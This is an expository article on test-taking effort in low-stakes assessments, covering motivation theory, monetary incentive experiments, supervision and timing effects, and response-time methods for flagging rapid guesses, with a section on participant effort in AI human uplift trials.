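# Test-taking effort in low-stakes assessments and the detection of disengaged participants

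## What test-taking effort is and why low-stakes tests lose it

Test-taking effort is how hard a person tries to answer a test's questions correctly, as distinct from what the person knows or can do. Anyone who treats a test score as a measure of ability assumes that the person tried. That assumption is usually safe for a university entrance examination, but much less so for a low-stakes assessment, whose result has little or no consequence for the person taking it. Some people stop trying on such tests, and their scores understate what they can do. Most research on this comes from schools and universities, but the problem can arise just as easily when experimenters pay volunteers to attempt a task.

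Suppose a student clicks through a 40-item multiple-choice test in four minutes and gets 10 answers right. That is six seconds an item, too little time to read most questions. If each item has four options, students who guess at random get 10 right on average, and about 80% of them get between 7 and 13. The score carries almost no information about ability, because a student who knew the whole subject but never looked at the questions would do about as well as one who knew nothing.

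Most disengaged students guess on only some of the items. Suppose a student guesses on a share *r* of the items, would get a proportion *p* right if she tried, and has a probability *g* of guessing correctly. Her expected proportion correct is (1 − *r*)*p* + *rg*, so guessing lowers it by *r*(*p* − *g*). If she would have got 80% and guesses on a quarter of a four-option test, she drops to about 66%. A classmate who would have got 30% and guesses just as often drops to about 29%. The same amount of guessing lowers the abler student's score far more, and neither total shows that the student guessed.

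Researchers call a response "solution behaviour" if the person tried to work out the answer, and a "rapid guess" if it came too quickly for the person to have read and considered the question. A disengaged person makes no real attempt, whether on a single item or throughout the test. A two-second answer to a long question is strong evidence that the person did not try, but a slow answer is only weak evidence that they did, since people can daydream for a minute and then guess. *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* (Lindner, Lüdtke and Nagy, 2019) makes this point about its own data, in which any response that is not a rapid guess counts as solution behaviour by default.

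### Tests with nothing riding on them

The best-known low-stakes assessments are large surveys of school systems. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which the OECD has run since 2000, tests samples of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science across dozens of countries. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's domestic equivalent, tests samples of students mostly in grades 4, 8 and 12. Each student answers only part of the pool of questions, and neither programme reports a score to the student or puts one on a school record. Students therefore have no personal reason to care about the results, though education ministries may care a great deal about the averages.

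Many students try even when a test is low-stakes. For *Test-taking motivation on low-stakes tests*, Eklöf asked 343 Swedish eighth-graders about TIMSS 2003, an international mathematics and science survey similar to PISA. Before the test, 89% said they were somewhat or very motivated to do their best on the mathematics items, and 76% said so afterwards. Some said they wanted Sweden to win, some felt responsible because the organisers had picked them, and others liked testing themselves or thought it would be fun. About 13% were clearly negative. Some of the unmotivated students explained that the result did not count towards their grades and that they would never learn it, while others simply disliked school or tests. Eklöf concluded that poor motivation was unlikely to have lowered Sweden's mathematics result, though this relies on what pupils were willing to say about themselves.

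Average effort does seem to rise with the stakes. The Student Opinion Scale, a ten-statement questionnaire that students fill in after a test, gives separate scores, from 5 to 25, for how important the test was to them and how much effort they made. *The Student Opinion Scale (SOS)* (Sundre, 2007) reports that first-year students at James Madison University averaged 14.9 for importance and 17.6 for effort on a compulsory set of tests in 2006 that had no consequences for them. Social work students sitting the final examination for their degree averaged 21.6 and 21.7. The comparison is loose because these were different students at different stages. Still, the gap between the groups is wider for importance than for effort, which suggests that a fair number of people work at tests they don't much care about.

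Students' behaviour during tests also suggests that a minority are disengaged. In *The Impact of Time of Day on Engagement and Performance*, Henriques, Leventhal and colleagues studied 1,397 first-year university students who took a 50-item ethical reasoning test remotely, knowing that it would not affect their grades. Roughly one in eight guessed rapidly on more than a tenth of the items.

### Expectancy, value and cost

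The usual explanation comes from expectancy-value theory, which Jacquelynne Eccles and colleagues developed in the 1980s to explain choices about achievement, such as whether to persist with a difficult subject. Effort depends on how well a person expects to do and how much they value doing well. The theory divides value into four parts: attainment value (the personal importance of succeeding), intrinsic value (enjoyment of the task), utility value (its usefulness for the person's goals), and cost, which counts against the other three. *Identifying low test-taking effort during low-stakes tests*, which presents a short effort questionnaire, counts as costs both the other activities a person gives up and the emotional toll. *Situated Expectancy Value Theory* (2020), a restatement by the theory's originators, gives cost particular attention and warns that the familiar diagrams make the theory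 look more static and linear than they intended.

On this account, the student with the four-minute test behaves reasonably. She may expect to do well if she tries, but the result is no use to her, the questions may bore her, and she would have to read forty items now when she could leave. *Low examinee effort in low-stakes assessment* (Wise and DeMars, 2005) sets out a theoretical model of test-taking motivation for this setting that follows expectancy-value reasoning. People work at a dull high-stakes test because they want what the result will bring. Without that consequence, effort has to come from interest, pride or goodwill, and a person is likely to disengage if these do not outweigh the burden of taking the test.

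Students' expectancy of success also affects their motivation. Lindner and colleagues point out that weaker students expect less success and must work harder for each correct answer, so the theory implies that they will be less motivated than strong students on the same test. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impact of Low Effort on Common Uses* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), also lists an overly demanding task and lack of self-belief among the reasons for not trying, along with mental fatigue and general disengagement from school.

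Wise and Smith proposed the demands-capacity model to explain why the same student tries on one item and guesses on the next. Each item demands some effort, depending on how much reading it requires or how complex its information is. The test-taker's capacity for effort at that moment depends on the stakes, tiredness, how interesting the earlier items were, and perhaps a wish to please a teacher. If capacity covers the demand, the person attempts the item, and otherwise guesses. Lindner and colleagues call the model vague about what sets capacity, which is a fair criticism because so many things could affect it. But the model fits one odd finding. Items with less text or with a picture get fewer rapid guesses, whereas an item's difficulty made no significant difference in work by Wise and others. Someone who guesses within seconds has seen how long the item is but hasn't had time to find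 out how hard it is.

### How large the score gap is, and how much of it is ability

Wise and DeMars reviewed 12 studies that compared the scores of more and less motivated students. The more motivated groups scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical student in the more motivated group outscored about 72% of the less motivated group. On the TIMSS scale, which has a standard deviation of 100 points, the difference would be 59 points.

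This figure is the number of points an unmotivated student would gain by trying only if the two groups were equally able to begin with. If more able students also try harder, part of the gap reflects ability and would remain even if everyone did their best.

Eklöf reports that Wise and DeMars answered this by showing a near-zero correlation between students' self-reported motivation and their scores on the SAT, the US college admission test. The SAT is a good measure of ability here because applicants have a strong reason to try, so low effort is unlikely to distort their scores. But most people with SAT scores who take university tests have already been through admissions, which narrows the range of ability and makes any correlation harder to detect.

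Ability and effort do appear to be linked among younger and more varied students. Lindner and colleagues gave 36 science items to 401 German fifth- and sixth-graders under low-stakes conditions. Students with lower general cognitive ability or smaller working memory began rapid guessing earlier in the test and increased it faster. The strongest predictors were working memory and attending a non-academic school. The stakes were presumably no higher on the ability tests than on the science items, so low effort could have both lowered ability scores and caused rapid guessing, which would explain some of the apparent link. This problem doesn't apply to school type, because the researchers didn't need a test to measure it.

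Self-reports add a further distortion, because students who sense that they did badly may say afterwards that they did not try. According to Sundre's manual, a low effort score can also reflect a lack of confidence. This would widen the gap between "motivated" and "unmotivated" groups even if real effort were the same in both, so 0.59 is best read as describing how such groups differ.

Random assignment can avoid the problem. In *Measuring learning outcomes in higher education*, Liu, Bridgeman and Adler (2012) randomly assigned students to three motivational conditions and found a substantial gap in scores between them. Differences in ability cannot easily explain this gap, so the result is better evidence than the older correlations that effort itself affects scores.

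### What low effort is not

Three other things can produce a low score that looks like disengagement, and each calls for a different response.

Running out of time can also cause rapid guessing. On a high-stakes test with a tight limit, a conscientious student with five items left and thirty seconds to go will fill in anything, because a guess might earn a mark. Those answers are rapid guesses by every measure, but the student was trying throughout. Measurement specialists call such a test speeded. Henriques and colleagues note that rapid guesses from time pressure typically occur when time is short, whereas disengaged guesses on low-stakes tests are more scattered. Disengaged guessing also becomes more common as a session goes on, however, so the time a person had left is a better guide to the cause than an item's position in the test. Someone who guessed on the last ten items with half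 an hour remaining was not short of time.

Low ability is harder to separate from low effort. In the clearest case, a weak student who tries spends a reasonable time on each item, gets many of the easy ones right and fails the hard ones, while a disengaged student scores near chance on both. According to the NCME slides, truly disengaged examinees guess for reasons other than the test's difficulty, and rapid guessing should ideally have little relation to achievement. The German results suggest that this is often not the case. A student with limited ability may find the items exhausting and give up sooner, which makes low ability a cause of low effort. The resulting score still understates the student's ability, but by less than it would for a strong student who guessed as often.

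Deliberate underperformance differs from low effort because the test-taker cares about the result. A pupil who wants to stay out of a harder class, or a claimant who wants to seem injured, may work carefully to fail. *Myths and realities*, which is about questionnaires on personal qualities, similarly says that respondents fake when they are overly motivated, and that lack of effort is the opposite problem. Response times may look normal, since a person who means to avoid the right answers has to find them first. A score below chance can reveal deliberate failure. A random guesser gets two or fewer right out of 40 four-option items about once in a thousand attempts, so a score that low suggests that the person knew many of the answers. A more cautious faker gets some items right on purpose, and the total then looks like genuine low ability.

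### Effort in human uplift trials

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called arms. Typically, one arm may use the AI system and the internet, and the other may use only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and the researchers compare the arms on an outcome such as a test score. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a small laboratory trial, measured whether novices could get bacteria to produce a particular protein. Because chance decides who gets the AI, a difference between the arms larger than luck would produce is evidence that the AI caused it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies this design to human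 performance of any kind, but some of the most consequential trials test whether AI could help someone do serious harm.

Random assignment spreads unmotivated participants evenly across the arms, on average, but it doesn't make them try. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* groups laboratory experiments with national assessments as settings where many people lack an incentive to perform as well as they can. A volunteer on a flat fee has much the same reasons to make little effort as a student taking NAEP. But participants in a misuse trial stand in for people who might cause harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, notes that threat models, which describe such people and how they might act, often involve highly motivated and persistent individuals. It recommends that trials set payments to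 give participants similar motivation. Otherwise, the trial may show what AI does for people who give up when the work gets tedious, which could differ a good deal from what it does for someone determined to finish.

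## Raising effort before and during a test

Researchers can discard or correct the results of people who did not try, but they can never recover how those people would have done if they had, so it is better to secure effort in the first place. Experiments on how to do this also give the best evidence of how much effort matters. If researchers randomly choose which students to pay for correct answers, and tell them only minutes before the test, those students have no time to learn more of the material. A difference in scores that is too large to be due to chance must then come from how the students worked during the test.

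An experiment that offers test-takers an incentive measures the effect of that incentive, which is usually smaller than the effect of full effort because some people ignore the offer. The result is also an average, so a gain of 0.2 standard deviations could mean that everyone improved a little, or that a fifth of the students improved by a full standard deviation while the rest, who were already trying, did not improve. This is one reason, besides differences in ability, why incentives produce gains far below the difference of 0.59 standard deviations that Wise and DeMars found between more and less motivated groups.

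### Paying students to try

American students in their last year of school are an obvious group to study because they are old enough to know that NAEP does not count. Braun, Kirsch and Yamamoto (2011), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Monetary Incentives on Performance*, tested about 2,600 of them on NAEP reading questions in 59 schools across seven states. Within each school, they randomly assigned students to one of three groups. The first group got no money, the second got $20 before starting, and the third got $5 before starting plus $15 for each of two randomly chosen questions if they had answered it correctly, for a maximum of $35. Nobody knew about the money before the day of the test.

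According to a summary by the Fordham Institute (2010), the unpaid students averaged 289.2 points, those paid a flat $20 scored 3.4 points higher than the unpaid students, and those paid for correct answers scored 5.5 points higher than the unpaid students. The standard deviation on this scale is a little under 40 points, so the gains are roughly 0.09 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The gain from the flat payment is more surprising, since a student could have clicked through the test and kept the $20. Perhaps the students felt they owed something in return, or took the money as a sign that the test mattered. The conditional offer did better at a similar cost. A student who gets 60% of the questions right can expect about $23. The experiment can't show whether students responded to the link between money and answers or to the larger maximum payment. It also used a single block of questions,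 while a real NAEP session has several, so it provides little evidence of how payment would affect students towards the end of a long test.

Other attempts with NAEP-style tests had less success. In *Final report of experimental studies on motivation and NAEP test performance*, O'Neil, Sugrue and colleagues (1997) tried several incentives on mathematics questions and found few significant differences, except in a group of 8th-graders paid according to the number of correct answers. In *Monetary Incentives for Low-Stakes Tests*, O'Neil, Abedi and colleagues (2004) offered 12th-graders money, which did not improve their performance.

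In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) gave each student in the incentive group an envelope containing 25 one-dollar bills, told them the money was theirs, and took back a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. The test had 25 questions from past PISA mathematics papers and lasted 25 minutes. The US sample was 447 tenth-graders from a high-performing private boarding school and a large public school. Another 280 students at three Shanghai schools took the test in Mandarin, where the incentive was an equivalent sum in renminbi.

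The US students who stood to lose money got between 1.4 and 1.6 more questions right than the unpaid students, a gain of 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations. In Shanghai the difference was about a quarter of a question, too small to distinguish from zero. The published version by Gneezy and colleagues (2019), which includes a fourth Shanghai school, has the same pattern. The researchers attribute the small effect in Shanghai to students already working near their limit. A ceiling on scores does not explain it, because the largest improvement in Shanghai was at the highest-scoring school.

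The pattern of blank answers supports the view that the US gain came from effort. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so a student who cared about the score should have answered everything. Unpaid US students left many more blanks in the second half of the test. Paying students raised the chance that they answered a second-half question by about 10 percentage points but made almost no difference in the first half. The share of attempted questions that they got right also rose by about 4 points, which suggests that they were not just filling the gaps with guesses.

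The weakest students attempted more questions too, but their scores barely changed. Scores rose among students whose earlier results and background predicted a score of at least 11 out of 25. This is consistent with the fact that someone who would get few questions right anyway loses little by guessing instead of trying. A successful incentive can therefore widen the measured gap between strong and weak students as well as raise the average. Boys in the US sample gained more than girls, 1.8 questions against 1.0.

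Gneezy and colleagues projected that such incentives would add 22 to 24 points to the US score in PISA mathematics, but this assumes that the effect would carry over to the whole country, which two schools cannot represent. They also framed the payment for correct answers as money students could lose, because earlier research suggested that incentives work best when the rule is simple and people believe they will be paid. An ordinary bonus, promised before the test and paid later, might have less effect.

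### What is left of the evidence from IQ tests

For years, the most dramatic estimate of how much rewards raise test scores came from a meta-analysis by Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues (2011), *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*. It pooled random-assignment experiments with a total of 2,008 participants and found that material rewards raised IQ scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 points. An effect that large is enough to cast doubt on much research that treats IQ scores as a measure of ability alone.

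Duckworth and her co-authors retracted their paper in May 2025. It included a 1978 study by the child psychologist Stephen Breuning, which reported large gains from rewards such as record albums and portable radios. A US government investigation found in 1987 that Breuning had fabricated results in other work, and the journal that published the 1978 study retracted it in December 2024. Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) reports that when Duckworth and her co-authors repeated their analysis without the study, the effect shrank but remained statistically significant. All four of their tests now gave strong evidence of publication bias, compared with only one before. Publication bias occurs when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Correcting for it reduced the estimate to 0.16, about 2.4 IQ points, with a confidence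 interval that included zero.

A true effect of about that size is plausible. It is close to the 0.14 from NAEP, and larger recent trials of cash incentives on cognitive tests found an effect of 0.17, with no sign that bigger payments worked better. *Is trying harder enough*, which cites those trials, argues that effort has no causal effect on cognitive scores.

In a preliminary study, 393 adults rated their effort on a short reasoning test both before and after taking it. The two ratings agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.61), but the later rating correlated 0.24 with the score and the earlier one only 0.03. People seem to judge how hard they tried partly by how well they think they did. If so, many published links between reported effort and performance arise because performance affects reported effort, not the reverse.

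In the main experiments, participants took two equally hard tests of picturing how folded paper would look when opened out. A random half were offered £2 if they scored higher on the second test than on the first. Because researchers can't assign effort at random, the study used the offer as an instrumental variable, estimating the effect of effort by dividing the offer's effect on scores by its effect on effort. This works only if the offer changes scores solely through effort. The offer raised the effort that people said they would make. The estimated effect of that effort on scores was 0.04 among 500 adults and 0.27 among another 1,237, and neither estimate was statistically significant.

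These results do not rule out a worthwhile effect. The interval around the second estimate runs from −0.07 to 0.62, and under the study's plan, only effects up to 0.2 counted as small. The interval is so wide because dividing by a modest change in effort magnifies noise in the scores.

The participants also seem to have been trying before they were offered a bonus. In the first experiment, they averaged 21.1 out of 25 for effort on the Student Opinion Scale after the unrewarded test, almost as high as Sundre's social work students after their final examination. They were recruited through Prolific, where participants build up a record of approvals and strikes, so they had some reason to work carefully. Each paper-folding test also lasted only three minutes, which left little time to get bored.

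*A moderate financial incentive can increase effort* tested the intelligence of 99 adults with and without a financial incentive. Reported effort was again higher with the incentive, but scores were unchanged. A sample of that size could easily miss a gain of 0.15.

Paying people seems to help when they could be trying harder, as in the second half of the US mathematics test, and to do little when they are already trying. This explanation is partly hindsight, and it doesn't explain why O'Neil's 12th-graders didn't respond to incentives. Still, incentives will probably matter more for a tedious day-long task than for a three-minute test.

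### Supervision, length and timing

Researchers can also supervise participants instead of paying them. In *Rapid guessing rates across administration mode and test setting*, Kroehne, Deribo and Goldhammer (2020) compared German university students who took tests of computer literacy and science in supervised groups with others who took the same tests alone online. They counted an answer as a rapid guess if the student gave it in less than a set fraction of the average time for that question. Students working alone made more rapid guesses on both tests. With the cut-off at a fifth of the average time, the difference was 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points for computer literacy and 2.1 to 4.3 for science. The difference ranged from 0.13 to 0.28 standard deviations, depending on the test and how the researchers set the cut-off.

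This effect is small, since three extra guesses in every hundred answers would lower the average score by about one percentage point. Supervision may not explain all of it, because the researchers picked certain universities for group sessions and tested everyone else online. They did randomly assign sessions to paper or computer, using digital pens to time the answers on paper. Paper produced slightly more rapid guessing on the computer literacy test, but the difference on the science test depended on the cut-off.

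Supervision also affects who finishes. Nobody left the group sessions early, whereas about 7% of those assigned to test online gave up before the end. Those who quit had not clearly guessed more often than those who stayed, so giving up and guessing may have different causes. A supervisor can keep people in the room who would otherwise have left, so a complete set of answers may include some from unwilling participants.

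Effort also declines over weeks. In *Changes in rapid-guessing behavior over a series of assessments*, DeMars (2007) studied university students who took eight tests over four weeks and earned course points for completing them, regardless of their scores. She varied the order, so the same test came early for some students and late for others. Both scores and response time effort (RTE), the share of a person's answers that are not rapid guesses, were higher when a test came in the first week than in the fourth. The difference in scores shrank when DeMars used a scoring method that allowed for rapid guesses, and shrank again when she removed students who made five or more rapid guesses in 30 answers. At least part of the decline in scores therefore came from reduced effort. Trials that bring people back for several sessions would benefit from varying the order of the tasks, because if everyone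 does the hardest task last, the researchers can't separate its difficulty from the participants' fatigue.

Effort also falls within a single sitting. Kroehne and colleagues found more rapid guessing on whichever of their two tests came second. In PISA data that Gneezy and colleagues analysed, US students were about 6 percentage points less likely to answer a mathematics question correctly if it came at the end of the session than at the beginning.

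Shortening a test is the obvious way to keep people trying, but fewer questions make the score noisier. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, falls from 0.90 to about 0.82, for example, when a test is cut in half and the remaining questions are similar to those removed. Shortening is still worthwhile if people were mostly guessing in the second half. A trial that compares group averages can also recover the lost precision by recruiting more people, but that doesn't make an individual student's score more precise.

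Wise and others found that rapid guessing in American schools rose steadily through the school day. As Henriques and colleagues recount, the share of 9th-graders flagged as disengaged in reading was 4.1% for tests starting at 7 a.m. and 11.6% for those starting at 2 p.m. However, local staff set the times, so different kinds of students may have been tested at different times, which weakens the evidence that time of day itself affects effort.

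Henriques and colleagues looked for the same pattern among their university students, who chose when to take the test at home. Those who started in the morning averaged 3.0 rapid guesses out of 50, and those who started after 10 p.m. averaged 4.0. The researchers interpret this as lower engagement later in the day, but the differences between the four periods were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.57). Scores differed by roughly one question between daytime and later starters, and the difference remained after the researchers removed disengaged students. Most likely, people who start a compulsory test late at night differ in other ways from people who start at noon. A trial can avoid this problem by scheduling both arms at the same times.

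### Messages before and during the test

Telling participants who will see their results costs less than paying them. Liu and colleagues varied this information between three groups, who took a multiple-choice test and wrote an essay, and the gap in scores suggests that a sentence or two in the instructions can affect performance. However, a researcher who says that someone will see the results must either share them or deceive the participants, and people who volunteer for a sensitive study, such as one on biological weapons, may have good reasons to want their results kept private.

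Effort-monitoring software can also respond to guessing during the test. It compares each response time with a threshold to identify rapid guesses, and when a person reaches a set number of them, it displays a warning or alerts the supervisor. Kroehne and colleagues suggest that such notifications could make unsupervised online testing more comparable with supervised sessions. Warnings reach only the people who are guessing, while they can still try harder, whereas paying everybody spends most of the money on people who would have tried anyway.

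A warning about answering too quickly may slow people down without making them try harder. Someone who learns that two-second answers set off an alert can wait ten seconds and guess anyway. The score is then no better, and the response times no longer reveal the guessing. To test whether warnings restore effort, researchers would have to randomise them among people whose fast answers would trigger one, then compare how many later questions each group gets right, not just how long they take to answer.

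In a human uplift trial, a rule that warns participants who answer too quickly could work differently in the two arms. A participant with an AI system may enter a correct answer within seconds of reading the chatbot's reply, and a threshold based on people working alone would flag some of these answers as guesses. If the software then warns the AI arm more often, the arms differ in warnings as well as in access to the AI.

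### Pay in studies of people working with AI

Researchers who study how people work with AI have not settled on a way to pay participants. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI help. Of the 88 papers that described a payment scheme, 47 combined base pay with a bonus, and most of the others paid only a fixed amount or rate. The papers rarely explained how the researchers had chosen the sum. A few cited the minimum wage or the recruitment site's recommendation, which are reasons to pay people fairly but have little to do with the behaviour a study needs. Kaur and colleagues propose that researchers decide which behaviour they want before setting the payment, and publish their reasoning along with the scheme. Their search ended in November 2023, so most of the work they reviewed predates today's more capable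 models.

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had online workers answer exam-style questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. They ran one pilot with 100 workers and no performance pay, and another with 60 workers who earned 10 cents for each correct answer. Because the pilots were separate, any difference in accuracy between them could reflect who signed up as well as what they earned.

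The researchers kept the 10-cent bonus for the main study of 650 workers, on top of a base payment of $5, because they reasoned that a real user would want to know the answer. A worker with 12 questions could add about $1.20 if each correct answer earned one bonus. They also required workers to send the chatbot at least one message per question and said they would flag token efforts such as a bare "hi". More than 99% of workers passed a separate attention check, mostly because such checks require little effort.

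The choice between flat and performance pay depends on how easily participants can collect the money without trying. A fixed fee for finishing rewards speed. An hourly rate removes the reason to rush, but it pays the same to someone who stares at the screen for an hour. A bonus for correct answers rewards the outcome that the researchers measure, and in the NAEP experiment it raised scores more than flat money did. But it doesn't motivate people who think they have no chance of earning it. On a hard laboratory or planning task where most novices fail, a single prize for complete success may motivate only a few of them. Paying for each completed step would give the others a reason to try.

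Bonuses also increase the temptation to cheat, which in an uplift trial can shrink the measured effect of the AI. Participants in the internet-only arm have the most to gain from cheating, because they could secretly use a chatbot. If they do, the arms become more alike. A flat fee gives them less reason to cheat. Chang and colleagues took steps to prevent the use of outside tools when they offered a bonus, and anyone who pays for results on a remote task needs to do the same. A supervised room, or a study computer that blocks other AI services, allows a larger bonus at less risk.

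Even when nobody cheats, the same bonus may motivate the two arms differently. If the AI makes correct answers easier to get, each hour of work earns more in the AI arm, and expectancy-value theory predicts that people there will try harder. Some of the difference between the arms would then come from motivation. Researchers may want to include this effect, because AI can also make people more willing to persist outside the laboratory. But a trial meant to represent people who would persist anyway would overstate what the AI adds. Researchers could avoid this by giving prizes to the best performers within each arm, so that a participant's chance of winning does not depend on having the AI. Ranking can discourage people who expect to come last, so this scheme is worth piloting first. The pilot would be more informative than ChatBench's pair if researchers randomly assigned the payment schemes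 within one group of recruits.

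## Using response times to find rapid guesses

Some people will guess however well researchers design the incentives. Computer-based tests can record how long each person takes on each question, and very short times reveal many of the guesses. Researchers set a time threshold for each question and classify any faster answer as a rapid guess. They then calculate the share of each person's answers that were slower than the threshold, and check that the flagged answers look like guesses. Most of the difficulty, and nearly all of the disagreement, is about where to set the threshold.

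In the 1990s, Deborah Schnipke distinguished solution behaviour from rapid guessing to study speeded tests, where people run out of time. Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong applied this distinction to low-stakes tests in 2005. *Comparing different response time threshold setting methods to detect low effort* (Soland, Kuhfeld and Rios, 2021) describes how Wise and Kong drew a histogram of response times for each item. Almost every histogram had two peaks, the earlier one below ten seconds, and Wise and Kong took the early peak to consist of rapid guesses.

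### From item times to response time effort

Wise and Kong also introduced response time effort (RTE), the share of a person's answers that are not rapid guesses:

RTE = (answers slower than their item's threshold) ÷ (all items answered)

Someone who makes 6 rapid guesses in 40 items has an RTE of 34/40, or 0.85. Researchers commonly treat anyone below 0.90 as disengaged, which would include this person.

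The same share, calculated across everyone who answered a given item, shows how much guessing occurs on that item. *An investigation of examinee test-taking effort on a large-scale assessment* (Wise, Setzer and colleagues, 2013) found rapid guesses in only about 1% of responses to a commercial low-stakes test.

If people can return to a question, the software should add up the time from all their visits. Otherwise, a two-second visit to change an answer will look like a rapid guess. If several questions share a page, the software may record only the total time, which hides a rapid guess on one of them. Very long times are ambiguous because the person may have been thinking hard or doing something else.

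### Constants, reading time and histograms

The simplest threshold is the same number of seconds for every item. *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked* gives three seconds as a rule of thumb, depending on how much reading the items require. Other researchers use five. Researchers can set a constant threshold before a study begins because it requires no data, and it works just as well with 30 participants as with 30,000. But five seconds may be plenty of time to answer a one-line vocabulary question, and nobody can read a long passage that fast.

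One refinement is to set longer thresholds for longer items. Adults read silently at roughly four words a second, so a 60-word question takes about 15 seconds to read in full. To allow for skimming, a researcher might set the threshold at a third of that. This method also needs no response data, but word count is a poor guide to the time needed for an item that consists mainly of a diagram or a calculation, and some people can answer after reading only the last line.

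With enough responses, researchers can look for the gap between the two peaks in the histogram, as Wise and Kong did. This bases the threshold on how people actually behaved on the item. However, two raters may choose different points, some histograms have only one peak, and inspecting thousands of them is a lot of work. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* describes a procedure that combines visual inspection with accuracy. The rater looks for a time below which people are right about as often as they would be by chance, and above which they do clearly better. For a question that people can hardly get right by guessing, such as one with a written answer, the chance level is zero.

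### A percentage of the average time

Wise and Ma wanted a rule that would work for very large item pools without anyone looking at a histogram. In 2012 they proposed setting each item's threshold at 10% of its mean response time, with a maximum of ten seconds. An item with a mean of 48 seconds has a threshold of 4.8 seconds. For an item with a mean of 150 seconds, 10% would be 15 seconds, so the threshold is the ten-second maximum.

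Suppose the person with six rapid guesses made three of them in two to four seconds on 48-second items, and the other three in six to nine seconds on 150-second items. A constant threshold of five seconds would flag only the first three, so her RTE would rise to 37/40, or 0.925, and she would pass the 0.90 cut-off. Now suppose she also answered two vocabulary items with a mean response time of 20 seconds in four seconds each. The 10% threshold for these items is two seconds, so the percentage rule would not flag her answers, but the constant threshold would flag both. Her RTE would then be 35/40, or 0.875, which is below the cut-off again.

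In this example the percentage rule makes better sense. Six seconds is very little for a question that takes other people two and a half minutes, and four seconds may be enough for someone who knows the word. But the choice of 10% is somewhat arbitrary. Soland and colleagues point out that both the 10% figure and the cap come from a single study, though a large one. Lindner and colleagues considered 10%, 15% and 20% of the mean response time for their German science items. They used several checks to choose between them, trying to catch as many guesses as possible without flagging genuine attempts.

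A mean is also easy to distort. If 99 people average 48 seconds on an item and one leaves it open for an hour, the mean rises to about 84 seconds and the threshold from 4.8 to 8.4 seconds. Lindner and colleagues guarded against this by capping times at two standard deviations above the item's mean, which affected 0.3% of their data. Heavy guessing lowers the mean. If 30% of people guess in three seconds and the rest take a minute, the mean is about 43 seconds and the threshold is 4.3 seconds, instead of the 6 it would be if everyone had tried. The rule therefore becomes more lenient on the items with the most guessing.

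### Fitting two overlapping distributions

Mixture models do the work of visual inspection with a formula. The researcher takes the logarithm of each response time, which makes the long right-hand tail more symmetrical, and assumes that the result is a blend of two bell curves:

*f*(*y*) = π₁*f*₁(*y*) + π₂*f*₂(*y*)

Here *y* is the log response time, *f*₁ is the curve for rapid guesses, *f*₂ is the curve for solution behaviour, and π₁ and π₂ are the shares of answers that belong to each. Software estimates the shares and the centre and width of each curve. This can separate the two groups even when they overlap too much to show two visible peaks.

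Researchers still have to choose a cutoff time, below which answers are flagged as guesses. One natural choice is the time at which the weighted curves cross (π₁*f*₁ = π₂*f*₂). An answer with that time is as likely to be a guess as a genuine attempt, and this cutoff minimizes the expected number of errors. Rios and Guo (2020) instead use the lowest point between the two peaks of the combined curve. This point generally differs from the crossing and can come noticeably earlier, although Soland and colleagues describe the two as the same. A third option is to set the cutoff so that the share of answers flagged equals the estimated share of guesses. The number of genuine answers wrongly flagged then equals the number of guesses missed.

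All of these methods depend on the early group being guessers. A mixture model can instead separate quick readers from slow ones, or a few very slow responders from everyone else, and the researcher can't tell from the fit alone which groups it has separated.

### Using accuracy to find the threshold

In 2016, Guo and colleagues proposed a method that uses answers as well as response times. For each time *t*, the researcher calculates the proportion correct among everyone who answered in *t* seconds or less. On a four-option item, this proportion should stay near 25% while it includes only guesses, then rise as it includes genuine attempts. The threshold is the longest time at which the proportion is still at or below chance. If the item is so hard that people do worse than chance overall, the threshold is instead the longest time at which the proportion is at or above chance. The method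 doesn't require a histogram with two peaks, and it assumes that rapid guesses should be no more accurate than chance.

People don't guess at random. Wise and Kuhfeld report in *What Happens When Test Takers Disengage?* that rapid guessers on MAP Growth, an American school test, preferred the middle options to the first and last. About a third of rapid guesses were right when the correct answer was B, compared with about a seventh when it was D.

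Such a bias can move the threshold a long way. Suppose 100 people guess on an item whose answer is D, 14 of them are right, and people who try are right 70% of the time. The running proportion correct reaches 25% only after it includes about 24 genuine answers, so the method flags those as guesses too. If the answer is B, the proportion may never fall to 25%, in which case the method gives no threshold.

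Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification*, propose a method that uses accuracy without assuming any chance level. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here, the question is how much it helps to know that an answer was fast when predicting whether it was right:

*I* = *H*(correct) − *H*(correct, given fast or slow)

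The uncertainty *H* for an event with probability *p* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain event. The last term is the average uncertainty within the fast and slow groups, weighted by group size. The researcher calculates *I* for every possible threshold up to the time at which fast and slow answers first become equally accurate, then chooses the threshold with the highest *I*.

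Suppose 1,000 people answer an item. Of these, 100 guess quickly and are right 25% of the time, and the other 900 try and are right 70% of the time. A threshold that separates the groups perfectly gives 0.055 bits of information about whether an answer is right. One that catches only half of the guesses gives 0.026 bits, because the remaining guesses are counted among the slow answers. One that catches all of the guesses along with 100 genuine attempts gives 0.025 bits. The information is highest at the correct threshold, but it is small even there, because most answers are slow and knowing that an answer was slow does little to predict whether it is right.

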